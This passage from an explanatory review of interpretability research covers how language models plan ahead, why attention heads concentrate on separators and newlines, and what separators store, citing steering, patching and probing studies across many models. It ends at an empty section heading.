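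Some evidence suggests that the rhyme also affects words earlier in the line. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from an "-ee" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme in one couplet, the most probable next word after "Now", the first word of the second line, changed from "it" to "all". But the overall probabilities barely changed, and "all" doesn't make an "-ight" rhyme any easier. There is therefore better evidence that models plan backward over the last few words of a line than that they plan the whole line.

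### Choosing "a" or "an"

The clearest examples of backward planning, such as choosing "an" before "accountant", cover only one or two tokens and don't involve a break. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

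They then looked for features that represented the planned noun and were active at "is", the word just before the article. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Amplifying the features fivefold made "an" more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even for the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", probably because models write "a" by default.

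The feature for "accountant" might raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the planned noun must influence the article largely through other features, including ones that promote "an".

A second task tested the choice between "is" and "are". After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the correct verb is "is", because only one dog remains. Models with 8 billion parameters or more got this right. The smallest models wrote "are" but still gave the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

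Maar and colleagues found that steering towards a noun such as "heart" instead of "eye" also changed the article before it in all 23 of their models. They tried steering at the last word of the question, at the question mark and at the newline after it. The last word worked best in most cases and the question mark in most of the others, so the newline was not usually the best place to steer.

Their test of "is" and "are" in Gemma 3 27B gave less consistent results. On a question about how many of 7 keys were left after 4 were lost, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and the number 1 in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered 1, so steering must have changed more than the verb. But across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 in only 9% of cases. When the answer was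 1, steering changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number. Steering can therefore change the verb without changing the planned answer.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found similar lookahead in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear map that takes the activations just before the article and predicts the final-layer vector at the article, which determines the next word. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. The map did much worse when they replaced the article with a random token.

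They also found a direction in the models' word embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. It correctly classified nearly all of a set of words with misleading spellings, such as "hour" and "university". Kim and Lee used their map to find the matching direction at the position before the article, and set the activations along it to the average value for the opposite article. At the best layers, this changed which article the model chose in roughly 84–90% of cases.

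These models are no larger than the Qwen3 models that failed Hanna and Ameisen's test. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. Kim and Lee kept only Wikipedia sentences in which the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so they measured how a model uses a correct forecast, not how often it makes one. The high rates also come from late layers, where the model may already have chosen the article. The direction Kim and Lee changed might partly encode that choice, and unlike Hanna and Ameisen, they did not hold other computations fixed.

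The ability to plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an" does not seem to carry over to other tasks. In Spanish, none of the Qwen3 models chose "la" in more than about 60% of cases that required it, and few features for the planned noun were active. In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions, and a different head in layer 39 matters more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each task, starting with the tasks that reduce training loss most. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up far more often in English text than rhyming couplets do.

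## Why do models attend so much to separators?

In most language models, many attention heads put nearly all their weight on a single token with little or no content, usually the first token in the text but sometimes a full stop or newline. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B put at least 80% of their attention, on average, on the start-of-text token. If newlines attract attention for the same reason as the first token, heavy attention to a line break is not evidence that a plan is stored there.

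### Weights that must sum to one

To decide where to attend, a head computes a query vector *q_i = W_Q x_i* at the current position and a key vector *k_j = W_K x_j* at each position it can see. The softmax function turns the match between query and keys into weights, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector:

*A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)*

Attention weights are exponentials divided by their total, so they are always positive and sum to one. If a head attends to opening quotation marks and the text has none, it disturbs the residual stream least by putting its weight on a token with a very short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality, ‖Σ_j A_ij v_j‖ ≤ Σ_j A_ij ‖v_j‖, which means that the head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths.

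In this invented example, the head can attend to a newline and two ordinary words.

| Token | Match score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Largest possible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newline | 4 | 0.965 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| "grey" | 0 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |
| "cat" | 0 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.018 |

The newline gets over 96% of the attention, but the head's output has a length of at most 0.13. Without the newline, each word would get half the attention, and the output could have a length of up to 1. If "cat" were an opening quotation mark with a score of 8, it would get 98% of the attention, and the output's length would be about 0.98. So the newline keeps the head's output small unless another token scores high enough to draw attention away from it.

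Barbero and colleagues describe a real head like this in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start token's was the shortest.

Training experiments support the softmax explanation. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer had to sum to one. Models of up to 1 billion parameters then formed no sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where a head must act only at a trigger token, a softmax model with low error has to form a sink at the other positions. A model with unnormalised attention solved the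 task about as well without forming a sink.

### How researchers found sinks, 2019 to 2024

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported the pattern in BERT, an earlier Google model that reads a whole passage at once instead of generating text. In layers 6 to 10, over half the attention went to a special separator token that ends each segment. In the deepest layers, many heads attended to full stops and commas instead.

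Clark and colleagues considered whether the separator collected a summary of its segment for other heads to read. If it did, heads at the separator should attend broadly over the segment, but more than 90% of their attention went to separators. In one head, objects attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's output. They concluded that attending to a separator was probably a way for a head to do nothing.

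Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. When Llama 2 13B kept just the last 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it was choosing between) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 brought it down to 5.40, and replacing those first four with newlines gave 5.60. So a newline can work as a sink, but in this test it did so because of its position rather than its meaning.

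Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected sinks to a few very large entries in the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. A text had at most four such entries, two at the first token and two at the first full stop or newline. Setting these entries to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average values didn't change accuracy. The entries are therefore essential to the model, but they are nearly the same in every text, so they can't encode a plan for a particular one.

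### Which newlines become sinks?

The answer varies between models. The table combines massive activation results from Sun, Chen and colleagues with sink results from *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Layer numbers may differ by one between the two papers.

| Model | Affected tokens | Layer where this begins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | First token only | 4 |
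| Llama 2 7B | First token, and the first full stop or newline | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | First token, separators, and words such as "and" and "of" | Not stated |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First token only | 1 |
| Qwen3 8B | First token, and 4 or 5 later tokens per text | 6 for the first token, 16 for the others |
| Qwen3 32B | First token, and over 1,100 later tokens per text | 6 for the first token, mostly 7 to 9 for the others |

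In Llama 2 7B, only the first newline or full stop is affected, so a break in the middle of a long answer normally wouldn't be. In Mixtral, most of the affected tokens are early in the text. Wong and colleagues found that Qwen models can form what they call secondary sinks at any position in long solutions to competition maths problems. Qwen3 8B has four or five sinks per solution, and solutions of this length usually contain many line breaks, so most breaks would be unaffected. Qwen3 32B has far more sinks, but many may not be at breaks. In a breakdown by token for Qwen3 14B, 20% of the secondary sinks were newlines and 14% were the digit 1. These percentages are rough, because they would fit a sample of only about 150 sinks, although the paper counts more than 7,000 in that model.

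The start-of-text token can also take over a separator's role. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has its massive activations at the first full stop when there is no start token. Placing a start token at the beginning removes them from the full stop. If the start token comes after the full stop, both tokens have them, because the full stop can't attend to later tokens.

Gemma is the most relevant model for the rhyme experiments. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tested the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold". Gemma 2 9B had massive activations with a start token but none without it, so the full stop did not produce them in the start token's place. The newline that affects rhymes in this model is therefore probably not this kind of sink, although one short input without a newline is weak evidence.

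### How a separator turns into a sink

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how separators come to draw so much attention in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it the same way in every text. In these layers, full stops and newlines also attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them, so they undergo nearly the same transformation.

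This turns the token's vector towards a direction **s**. An early feed-forward component then computes roughly λ(**s**·**h**)² for a few entries of the residual stream, where **h** is the token's normalised vector and λ is very large. The result is negligible for most tokens, because their **s**·**h** is close to zero, but enormous for a token aligned with **s**. The huge values stay in the residual stream until one or more late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

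In between, each layer rescales the vector to a standard length before using it. A few entries account for nearly all of the length, so rescaling shrinks everything else almost to nothing. In Llama 2 7B, the affected tokens' vectors differed before the early feed-forward step, but afterwards they had cosine similarities close to 1. Their keys are therefore nearly constant too, so attention heads can learn queries that match them in any text.

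Secondary sinks form in later layers than the start token's sink. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces, they behave like ordinary tokens up to layer 22, where a feed-forward component turns their representations towards the start token's direction. The effect lasts between 2 and 22 layers, depending on the sink. A newline could therefore supply content in early layers and act as a sink in later ones, so a result from one layer doesn't show its role in the others.

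### What purpose do sinks serve?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent too much mixing. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing to the blend. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token.

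If this explanation is right, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with a strong sink rises from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. Small models trained on sequences of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer sequences had many.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with 7-billion-parameter models. When they trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, 46% of heads had a sink. This fell to 13%, with no loss of accuracy, when they excluded predictions in the first 1,024 positions from training. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. Limiting mixing in long texts can't be the whole explanation, because models trained only on predictions with a long context should then have had more sinks.

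Both explanations treat a sink as a way to turn a head off, and changes to the architecture support this. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output *Y* by a learned gate, *Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)*. The gate's values lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token's vector *X*, so a head can produce almost no output wherever it attends. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate slightly improved text prediction and reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, that share fell from 83% to 4%. Attention maps from gated models should therefore be easier to interpret, though they still don't show what a head does with the information.

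Gating the value vectors instead removed most of the massive activations but left 30% of attention on the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also greatly reduced massive activations with extra normalisation, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed. So a newline without massive activations could still be a sink.

### Are sinks really empty?

Some researchers argue that sinks do contribute something. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a sink's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, but tends to point slightly away from them. *Contribution Weights* (2026) argues that sinks actively cancel small, unhelpful contributions from other tokens. In its experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, setting the first token's value vector to zero in most layers moved the outputs of weakly active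 heads towards the directions of content words. If this argument is right, sinks do more than take up spare attention, but cancelling these contributions does not require any information about later text.

*Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that a sink can label the tokens that attend to it. In its theoretical model, every token after a separator attends to that separator and receives the same large value, which works as a tag. The next layer uses the tag to average only the tokens after the separator. Deleting the separator's content would break this computation, but the tag marks only which side of the separator a token is on. A newline used this way would help the model keep track of structure without containing a plan for the next line.

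### Checking whether a newline supplies content

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector gives a first estimate of how much a token contributes. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that similar weighting reduced the apparent attention to special tokens. But even a large contribution can be the same in every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention sinks in Llama 2 7B added nearly identical vectors at every position and in different texts. Researchers therefore also need to check whether a newline's contribution varies with what the model writes next.

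A change in attention to a separator from one text to another doesn't show that the model is using information stored there. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that attention to the start token, a common attention sink, varied with the prompt in the middle layers of a small Pythia model. A head may attend less to a sink because other tokens contain useful information.

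Removing the token is harder to interpret. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had a start token in first position. Without it, their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, although the token had never carried any information about the text. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that a token supplied content. Removing a token that did supply content may also have little effect, because other tokens may hold the same information. In models that process both images and text, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that when a sink among the image tokens was removed, the attention it had received moved to the sink in the text, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

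Patching gives clearer results because it keeps a newline in place and changes only its content. In Gemma 3 27B, swapping that content changed the rhyme, so the newline is not just a sink. The swaps failed in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, which is consistent with the newline being a sink, but also with it being an ordinary token that holds a copy of the rhyme the model doesn't use.

### Distorted probes and similarity scores

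Massive activations can also mislead researchers who never look at attention. Suppose two newlines have residual stream vectors with 4,096 entries. The same entry is 1,000 in both vectors, and the other entries are around 0.3 in size and unrelated across the two. The cosine similarity is then 1,000² / (1,000² + 4,095 × 0.3²), or about 0.9996. The newlines look almost identical even if one is followed by a line about volcanoes and the other by a line about bees. Removing the huge entry from both vectors before comparing them would reveal the difference.

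Huge entries can also dominate a probe's training unless researchers first rescale every entry to a similar range, as Pochinkov and colleagues did for their trained paragraph decoder. Even after rescaling, a probe may learn to detect which newlines are sinks. In Llama 2 7B, this could mean detecting the first newline in the text. If the first newline usually precedes one kind of content and later newlines another, the probe would seem to predict what comes next. Testing it only on newlines in the same position would remove this shortcut.

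Rescaling can also make a probe more sensitive than the model to small entries in a vector. The model's own layers normalise the whole vector, so at a token with massive activations the smaller entries shrink to almost nothing. A probe that rescales each entry separately can still read them. This could be another reason a rhyme is readable at a newline but has no effect on the next line. Measuring how large the activations are at the line breaks in couplets would show whether this explanation applies there.

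## Do separators store a summary of the text they close?

The full stop at the end of a sentence is the first token that can attend to every word in it, so it is a natural place to store a summary of the sentence. If separators store such summaries, they do more than absorb attention and can influence later text, even if the model never uses separators to plan.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

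In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia 2.8B short stories about how two people feel about parties. Both people are invited to a gala, and the story stops mid-sentence, for example at "John feels very". If John hates parties, the model should rate "nervous" as more likely than "excited".

To find out where the model gets John's attitude from, the researchers patched in activations from stories with the opposite attitudes. They kept the attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift to other tokens. Patching the phrases about parties together with their commas reduced the gap between the scores of the two words by 75%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%).

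These commas can't hold a plan to write "nervous", because only the last few words of the story specify whose feelings the model must describe. At each comma, the model can only store a fact about the person just mentioned.

The model relied more on punctuation as the distance grew. In stories with a full stop after each phrase, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15. If this trend continues, separator storage could matter a great deal in long outputs, but the experiment covered only one kind of story and short distances.

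The researchers also tested film reviews that contained commas and that the model had classified correctly. They removed the sentiment direction, a single direction in the activations that separates positive from negative text. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token and to 82% when they removed it only at commas, so commas account for nearly half of the lost accuracy. They account for only about a quarter of the effect on a finer measure, the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative", which fell by 71% with removal at every token and by 18% with removal only at commas.

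*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. If so, these figures could be too low. But replacing the whole vector at each comma with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 19 points.

Separators aren't the only tokens that can store sentiment. On simpler review prompts, GPT-2 small gathered it at the word "movie" near the end.

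### What a full stop contains

The vector at a full stop can encode every word of a simple sentence, not only its mood. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a six-layer transformer to write out the preceding sentence or list from a single full-stop vector, and counted an answer as correct only if every word matched. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", accuracy was perfect in every model and at every layer they tested, including the first. It was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for more complex sentences.

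The simple sentences used only 80 occupations and 16 verbs, which allows about 100,000 combinations. Identifying one takes about 17 bits, very little for a vector with thousands of entries. A full stop in an ordinary document may preserve much less of its sentence. According to *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), the last token is also a poorer representation of a sentence than an average over several tokens.

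In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how well the earlier text can be reconstructed from punctuation and from other kinds of token. They combined the vectors from all layers at one token into a single vector *e_i*, then trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The reconstruction loss is *C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)*, so a lower loss means that *e_i* contains more information about the earlier text. On Wikipedia text, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest losses in models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, while nouns had some of the highest.

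One plausible reason that punctuation and determiners hold so much context is that they have little content of their own, which leaves more room for it. Closing a unit of text can't be the only reason, because determiners such as "the" open a phrase instead of closing one.

### Does the model need its punctuation?

Both decoding studies trained new networks to read the vectors, so they show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted punctuation from the input. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points across four models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell more on BABILong, where the model must find and combine facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text.

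| Model | Original text | Without punctuation | Without articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0% | 37.7% | 38.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.8% | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6% | 33.3% | 34.8% |

Text without punctuation is also harder to read because separate facts run together, so the losses don't show that the model had stored anything at the missing tokens. Deleting articles, which are determiners, made almost no difference in two of the four models. Earlier text can therefore be easy to reconstruct from a kind of token that the model hardly needs.

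Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, changed activations and left the text intact. They fine-tuned three small models to judge from a set of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Then, one layer at a time, they set the activations at full stops and question marks to zero, and counted punctuation as necessary at that layer if accuracy collapsed. They also tried zeroing everything except punctuation, and counted punctuation as sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

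Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, but in only 1 of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

Even the GPT-2 result provides little evidence about full stops. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was sufficient, and in the example prompts it is the final token, from which the model produces its answer. In the first five layers, full stops were necessary but not sufficient.

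Zeroing can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to missing information. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy stayed high when the researchers zeroed everything except the question mark, but fell when they zeroed only the full stops. This is hard to explain if the full stops supplied facts that the model needed at that layer, because the first test zeroed them too.

Swapping activations gave clearer evidence of storage. In one example, the researchers replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In the DeepSeek model, swaps at layer 4 made the answer match the prompt the new vector came from in about 60% of cases, compared with about 20% at other layers. The swap also had its strongest effect at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it had almost no effect in Gemma.

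In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the effect of swapping the words of the first sentence dropped at about the layer where the full stop's effect peaked. This resembles the handoff from the rhyme word to the newline in Gemma 3 27B. As with rhymes, this pattern appears in only some models.

Two further experiments suggest that models often rely little on copies held at punctuation. McCoy and colleagues edited the representation of a word in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, to make the model behave as if the input had contained a different word. Editing only the vectors at the word worked almost as well as also editing the traces it had left at later tokens, so the model seems to get a word's identity mainly from the vectors at that word. Editing the word alone worked much less well when the researchers tried to change its role in the sentence, such as which noun an adjective described. The inputs were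 short, and the model may rely more on later copies over longer distances, as Pythia did in the party stories.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took vectors from written solutions to arithmetic problems and moved them, one at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asked for the answer without any working. Without this change, Llama 3.1 8B was right 9% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 20%. Vectors from punctuation raised these rates only slightly, to 16% and 22%, while vectors from verbs raised them to 42% and 47%.

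If punctuation held a good summary of the solution so far, vectors from punctuation should have done better. But vectors from verbs often made the model write out its reasoning, which improves accuracy by itself, so their advantage doesn't necessarily mean that they contained more of the solution.

### Keeping the separators and discarding the words

A more demanding test is to let the model attend to the separators but not to the words they close. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does this to save memory. Normally, the software stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token as a model generates text, so memory use grows with the text. SepLLM keeps only the vectors for the first few tokens, the *n* most recent tokens and all separators, which include full stops, commas and newlines.

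An attention mask enforces the same limits while the model reads its prompt. Its entry *M_ij* is 1 if token *i* may attend to the earlier token *j*, and 0 otherwise. When *M_ij* is 0, the software replaces the match score between the two tokens with −∞. Since exp(−∞) = 0, token *j* gets no attention from token *i*.

In this example, the text is "Ann owns bees. Bob keeps goats. Both", and each token can attend only to the first token, all earlier separators and the three tokens before it.

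1. The first full stop can see "Ann", "owns" and "bees", so it can gather information about the whole sentence.
2. "Both" can see "Ann", the two full stops, "keeps" and "goats", but not "owns", "bees" or "Bob".
3. If the model uses the fact that Ann owns bees, it must get it through the first full stop or through a chain of nearby tokens. For example, "keeps" can see "bees", and "Both" can see "keeps" one layer later.

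Chen and colleagues measured what the separators add to such chains by comparing SepLLM with methods that keep other tokens. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, without retraining, on a maths test (GSM8K) and a knowledge test (MMLU).

| Tokens kept besides the first few | Memory, maths | Accuracy, maths | Memory, knowledge | Accuracy, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.3% | 100% | 65.7% |
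| Separators and last 256 | 47% | 77.2% | 45% | 64.7% |
| Every fourth token and last 256 | 49% | 72.3% | 53% | 62.9% |
| Last 380 | 48% | 71.4% | 53% | 63.4% |
| Last 256 | 26% | 68.6% | 38% | 62.1% |

Keeping separators let the model use less than half the memory with almost no loss of accuracy in maths. Keeping every fourth token instead used slightly more memory and lowered accuracy by five points, so separators are more useful than tokens at regular intervals. The kind of separator also matters. With four kinds instead of the usual nine, maths accuracy was 76.9% at 38% of the memory. With only two kinds, it fell to 70.4%, although memory use barely changed.

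The maths result may not require detailed summaries. Judging by the memory figures, the average text was about 1,000 tokens long, and it included eight worked examples. The last 256 tokens probably covered most of the actual question and the solution so far. The separators would then mainly have had to preserve the worked examples, and a rough summary of those may be enough.

Separators could also help for reasons other than the information they store. The model normally gives them a lot of attention, so removing them may disrupt its processing even if they store little. One could test this by keeping the separators but replacing the stored vectors of each kind with their average.

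Chen and colleagues also asked SepLLM to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. It succeeded in most cases, and they take this as evidence that separators hold the information. But in the Llama version of this test, the first two and last two layers could still attend to every token, so the model could have read the sentence directly, without relying on separators.

Retraining lets a model adapt to the mask. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 56.0% in maths using 47% of the memory, compared with 54.4% for the original. The instruction-tuned version reached 77.6% after only 200 steps. The original models didn't get this extra training, which may explain the small gains.

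The researchers also trained a 160-million-parameter model from scratch with the mask. When it could see the last 128 tokens, it predicted the final word of a passage correctly 33.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for an ordinary model, and used 32% as much memory. With only the last 64 tokens, accuracy fell to 29.0%. Because this training pushes the model to pass information through separators, it shows that models can learn to store information there, but not that ordinary models do. The results without retraining are better evidence about ordinary models, but they would look the same if separators held plans as well as summaries.

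### How a newline stores the width of a line

Researchers know exactly what a newline stores in fixed-width text and how the model uses it. Fixed-width text, such as old emails and some source code, limits each line to a set number of characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break such lines. The text never states the width, and the model reads tokens rather than characters, but by the third line it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability.

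It does this in four steps:

1. At each newline, the model represents the length of the line that has just ended.
2. Within the next line, attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters the line contains so far.
3. Other heads compare this count with the width stored at the newline. Their queries and keys match best when the count is slightly below the width, so they attend strongly to the newline as the limit approaches. Several heads that respond at different distances from the limit together estimate how many characters remain.
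4. Near the end of the network, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it expects to write next. If the word doesn't fit, it predicts a newline.

In one prompt, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, so the model breaks the line first. The researchers could change whether the model broke the line by replacing the part of the activations that encodes the character count with the average for a different count. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, drew some attention heads away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the line break.

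Here the model plans the line break before reaching it, rather than using the break to plan what follows. At the last word of the line, the model already represents the next word, "aluminum", and the length of that word helps determine whether a newline comes first. This lookahead reaches just past the break. The newline before that line contributes only a measurement of finished text.

Because all the lines have nearly the same length, a probe at a newline could predict the length of the next line to within about a word even if the model had not planned any of that line.

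The newline also serves as an attention sink for the counting heads of step 2. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line. This adds a rough value to the character count, so the sink provides useful information in this case.

### Telling a summary from a plan

A record of earlier text can predict later text, and line width is a simple example. A stored summary of a paragraph's subject can also predict what follows, so the scores of the paragraph decoders in *ParaScopes* don't establish that the model has a plan.

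Interventions alone can't show whether a separator stores a plan or only facts about the earlier text. The commas in the party stories held only facts about the two people, yet patching them changed a later word in a predictable way, as we would expect if they stored a plan.

A better experiment would keep the first paragraph the same word for word and vary the topic of the second. A request at the start could ask for either opera or bridges as the second topic. The request has to differ because the activations at the break would be identical if all the text before it were. The reverse experiment would keep the second topic and vary the first paragraph, for example between bees and volcanoes. In both experiments, researchers would replace the activations at the break with those from the other text.

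| Difference between the two texts | If the break holds only a summary of the first paragraph | If the break holds only a plan for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Second topic | The topic stays the same | The topic changes to that of the other text |
| First paragraph | Later references to the first paragraph may change | Nothing important changes |

If the topic did change, the break might still hold only a copy of the request. An experiment could test this by replacing the topic in the request with a rule, such as "write next about the longest word in the list", and giving the two texts different lists. The model would then apply the rule to the list in the patched text if patching transferred a copy of the rule, but write about the word chosen from the other list if patching transferred a plan.

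The closest work to this experiment is on couplets. Maar and colleagues steered the newline towards "night" or "light". Because the two words rhyme, a stored rhyme sound alone couldn't make one more likely than the other. The steering had some effect, though the topic of the line may explain part of it.

Storage and planning can also overlap. Gemma 2 9B seems to store the rhyme sound at the newline only when a rhyme is still to come. This prepares for the rhyme even if the model has not yet chosen the rhyming word.

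## Do reasoning models choose their next step at step boundaries?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, usually in short paragraphs separated by double newlines. A single response can contain more than a hundred of these breaks, and after each one the model may continue, check its work or try another approach. If models plan long texts at breaks, the activations there should determine the next step.

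Researchers don't agree on what a step is. *TRACES* (2026) lists several ways to divide a reasoning trace, including by sentence, at double newlines, at special markers and with another model. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work uses double newlines, although these can fall in the middle of code, a derivation or a list of cases. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) checked 92,448 traces and found no double newline split across two tokens. Some tokens that contain a double newline also include the punctuation before it, as in Llama 3.

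### Which sentences change the answer?

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of influence within a trace. It used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and selected ten maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. The study took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

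For each sentence *S*, the model finished the trace 100 times with *S* in place and 100 times from just before *S*, where it could write a different sentence *T*. The researchers kept only the cases in which *T* differed in meaning from *S*, and compared the final answers *A′* in those cases with the answers *A* that followed *S*:

*importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A | S) ]*

The divergence *D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]* is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. For example, if the model answers "19" in 80% of completions with the sentence and 30% without it, and "20" in the rest, the importance is 0.58.

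Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, such as those beginning with "Wait", had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. Plans and doubts made up about 30% of sentences, and calculations and facts about 53%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. An older method, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, ranked calculations highest. This method gives a low score to a sentence that starts a useful calculation, because the model must answer before doing the calculation.

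In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons toward the wrong answer, 20, because it overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it starts to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the right answer, 19. The share of correct completions fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply with sentence 13.

This rise suggests that the model had not chosen the conversion before it wrote sentence 13. If it had, most completions from the preceding boundary would have included the conversion, and the share of correct answers would already have been high. The activations at that boundary gave the conversion some probability, but random sampling determined whether the model wrote it.

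When Bogdan and colleagues resampled plans and doubts, a large proportion of the replacements differed in meaning from the originals, while calculations changed less often. So plans and doubts, the most influential sentences, are among those that the preceding activations determine least. The activations do seem to make certain kinds of step more likely, because a doubt was usually replaced by another doubt, though plans were more often replaced by other kinds of sentence.

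A model can also write its plan in the text. It can then attend to those sentences as it generates later tokens, so it does not need to store a hidden plan at a break. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence proposing to count the 4s in the units place made "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely to appear later. The remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of a sentence announcing a recheck by 32 points.

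### What the attention measurements add

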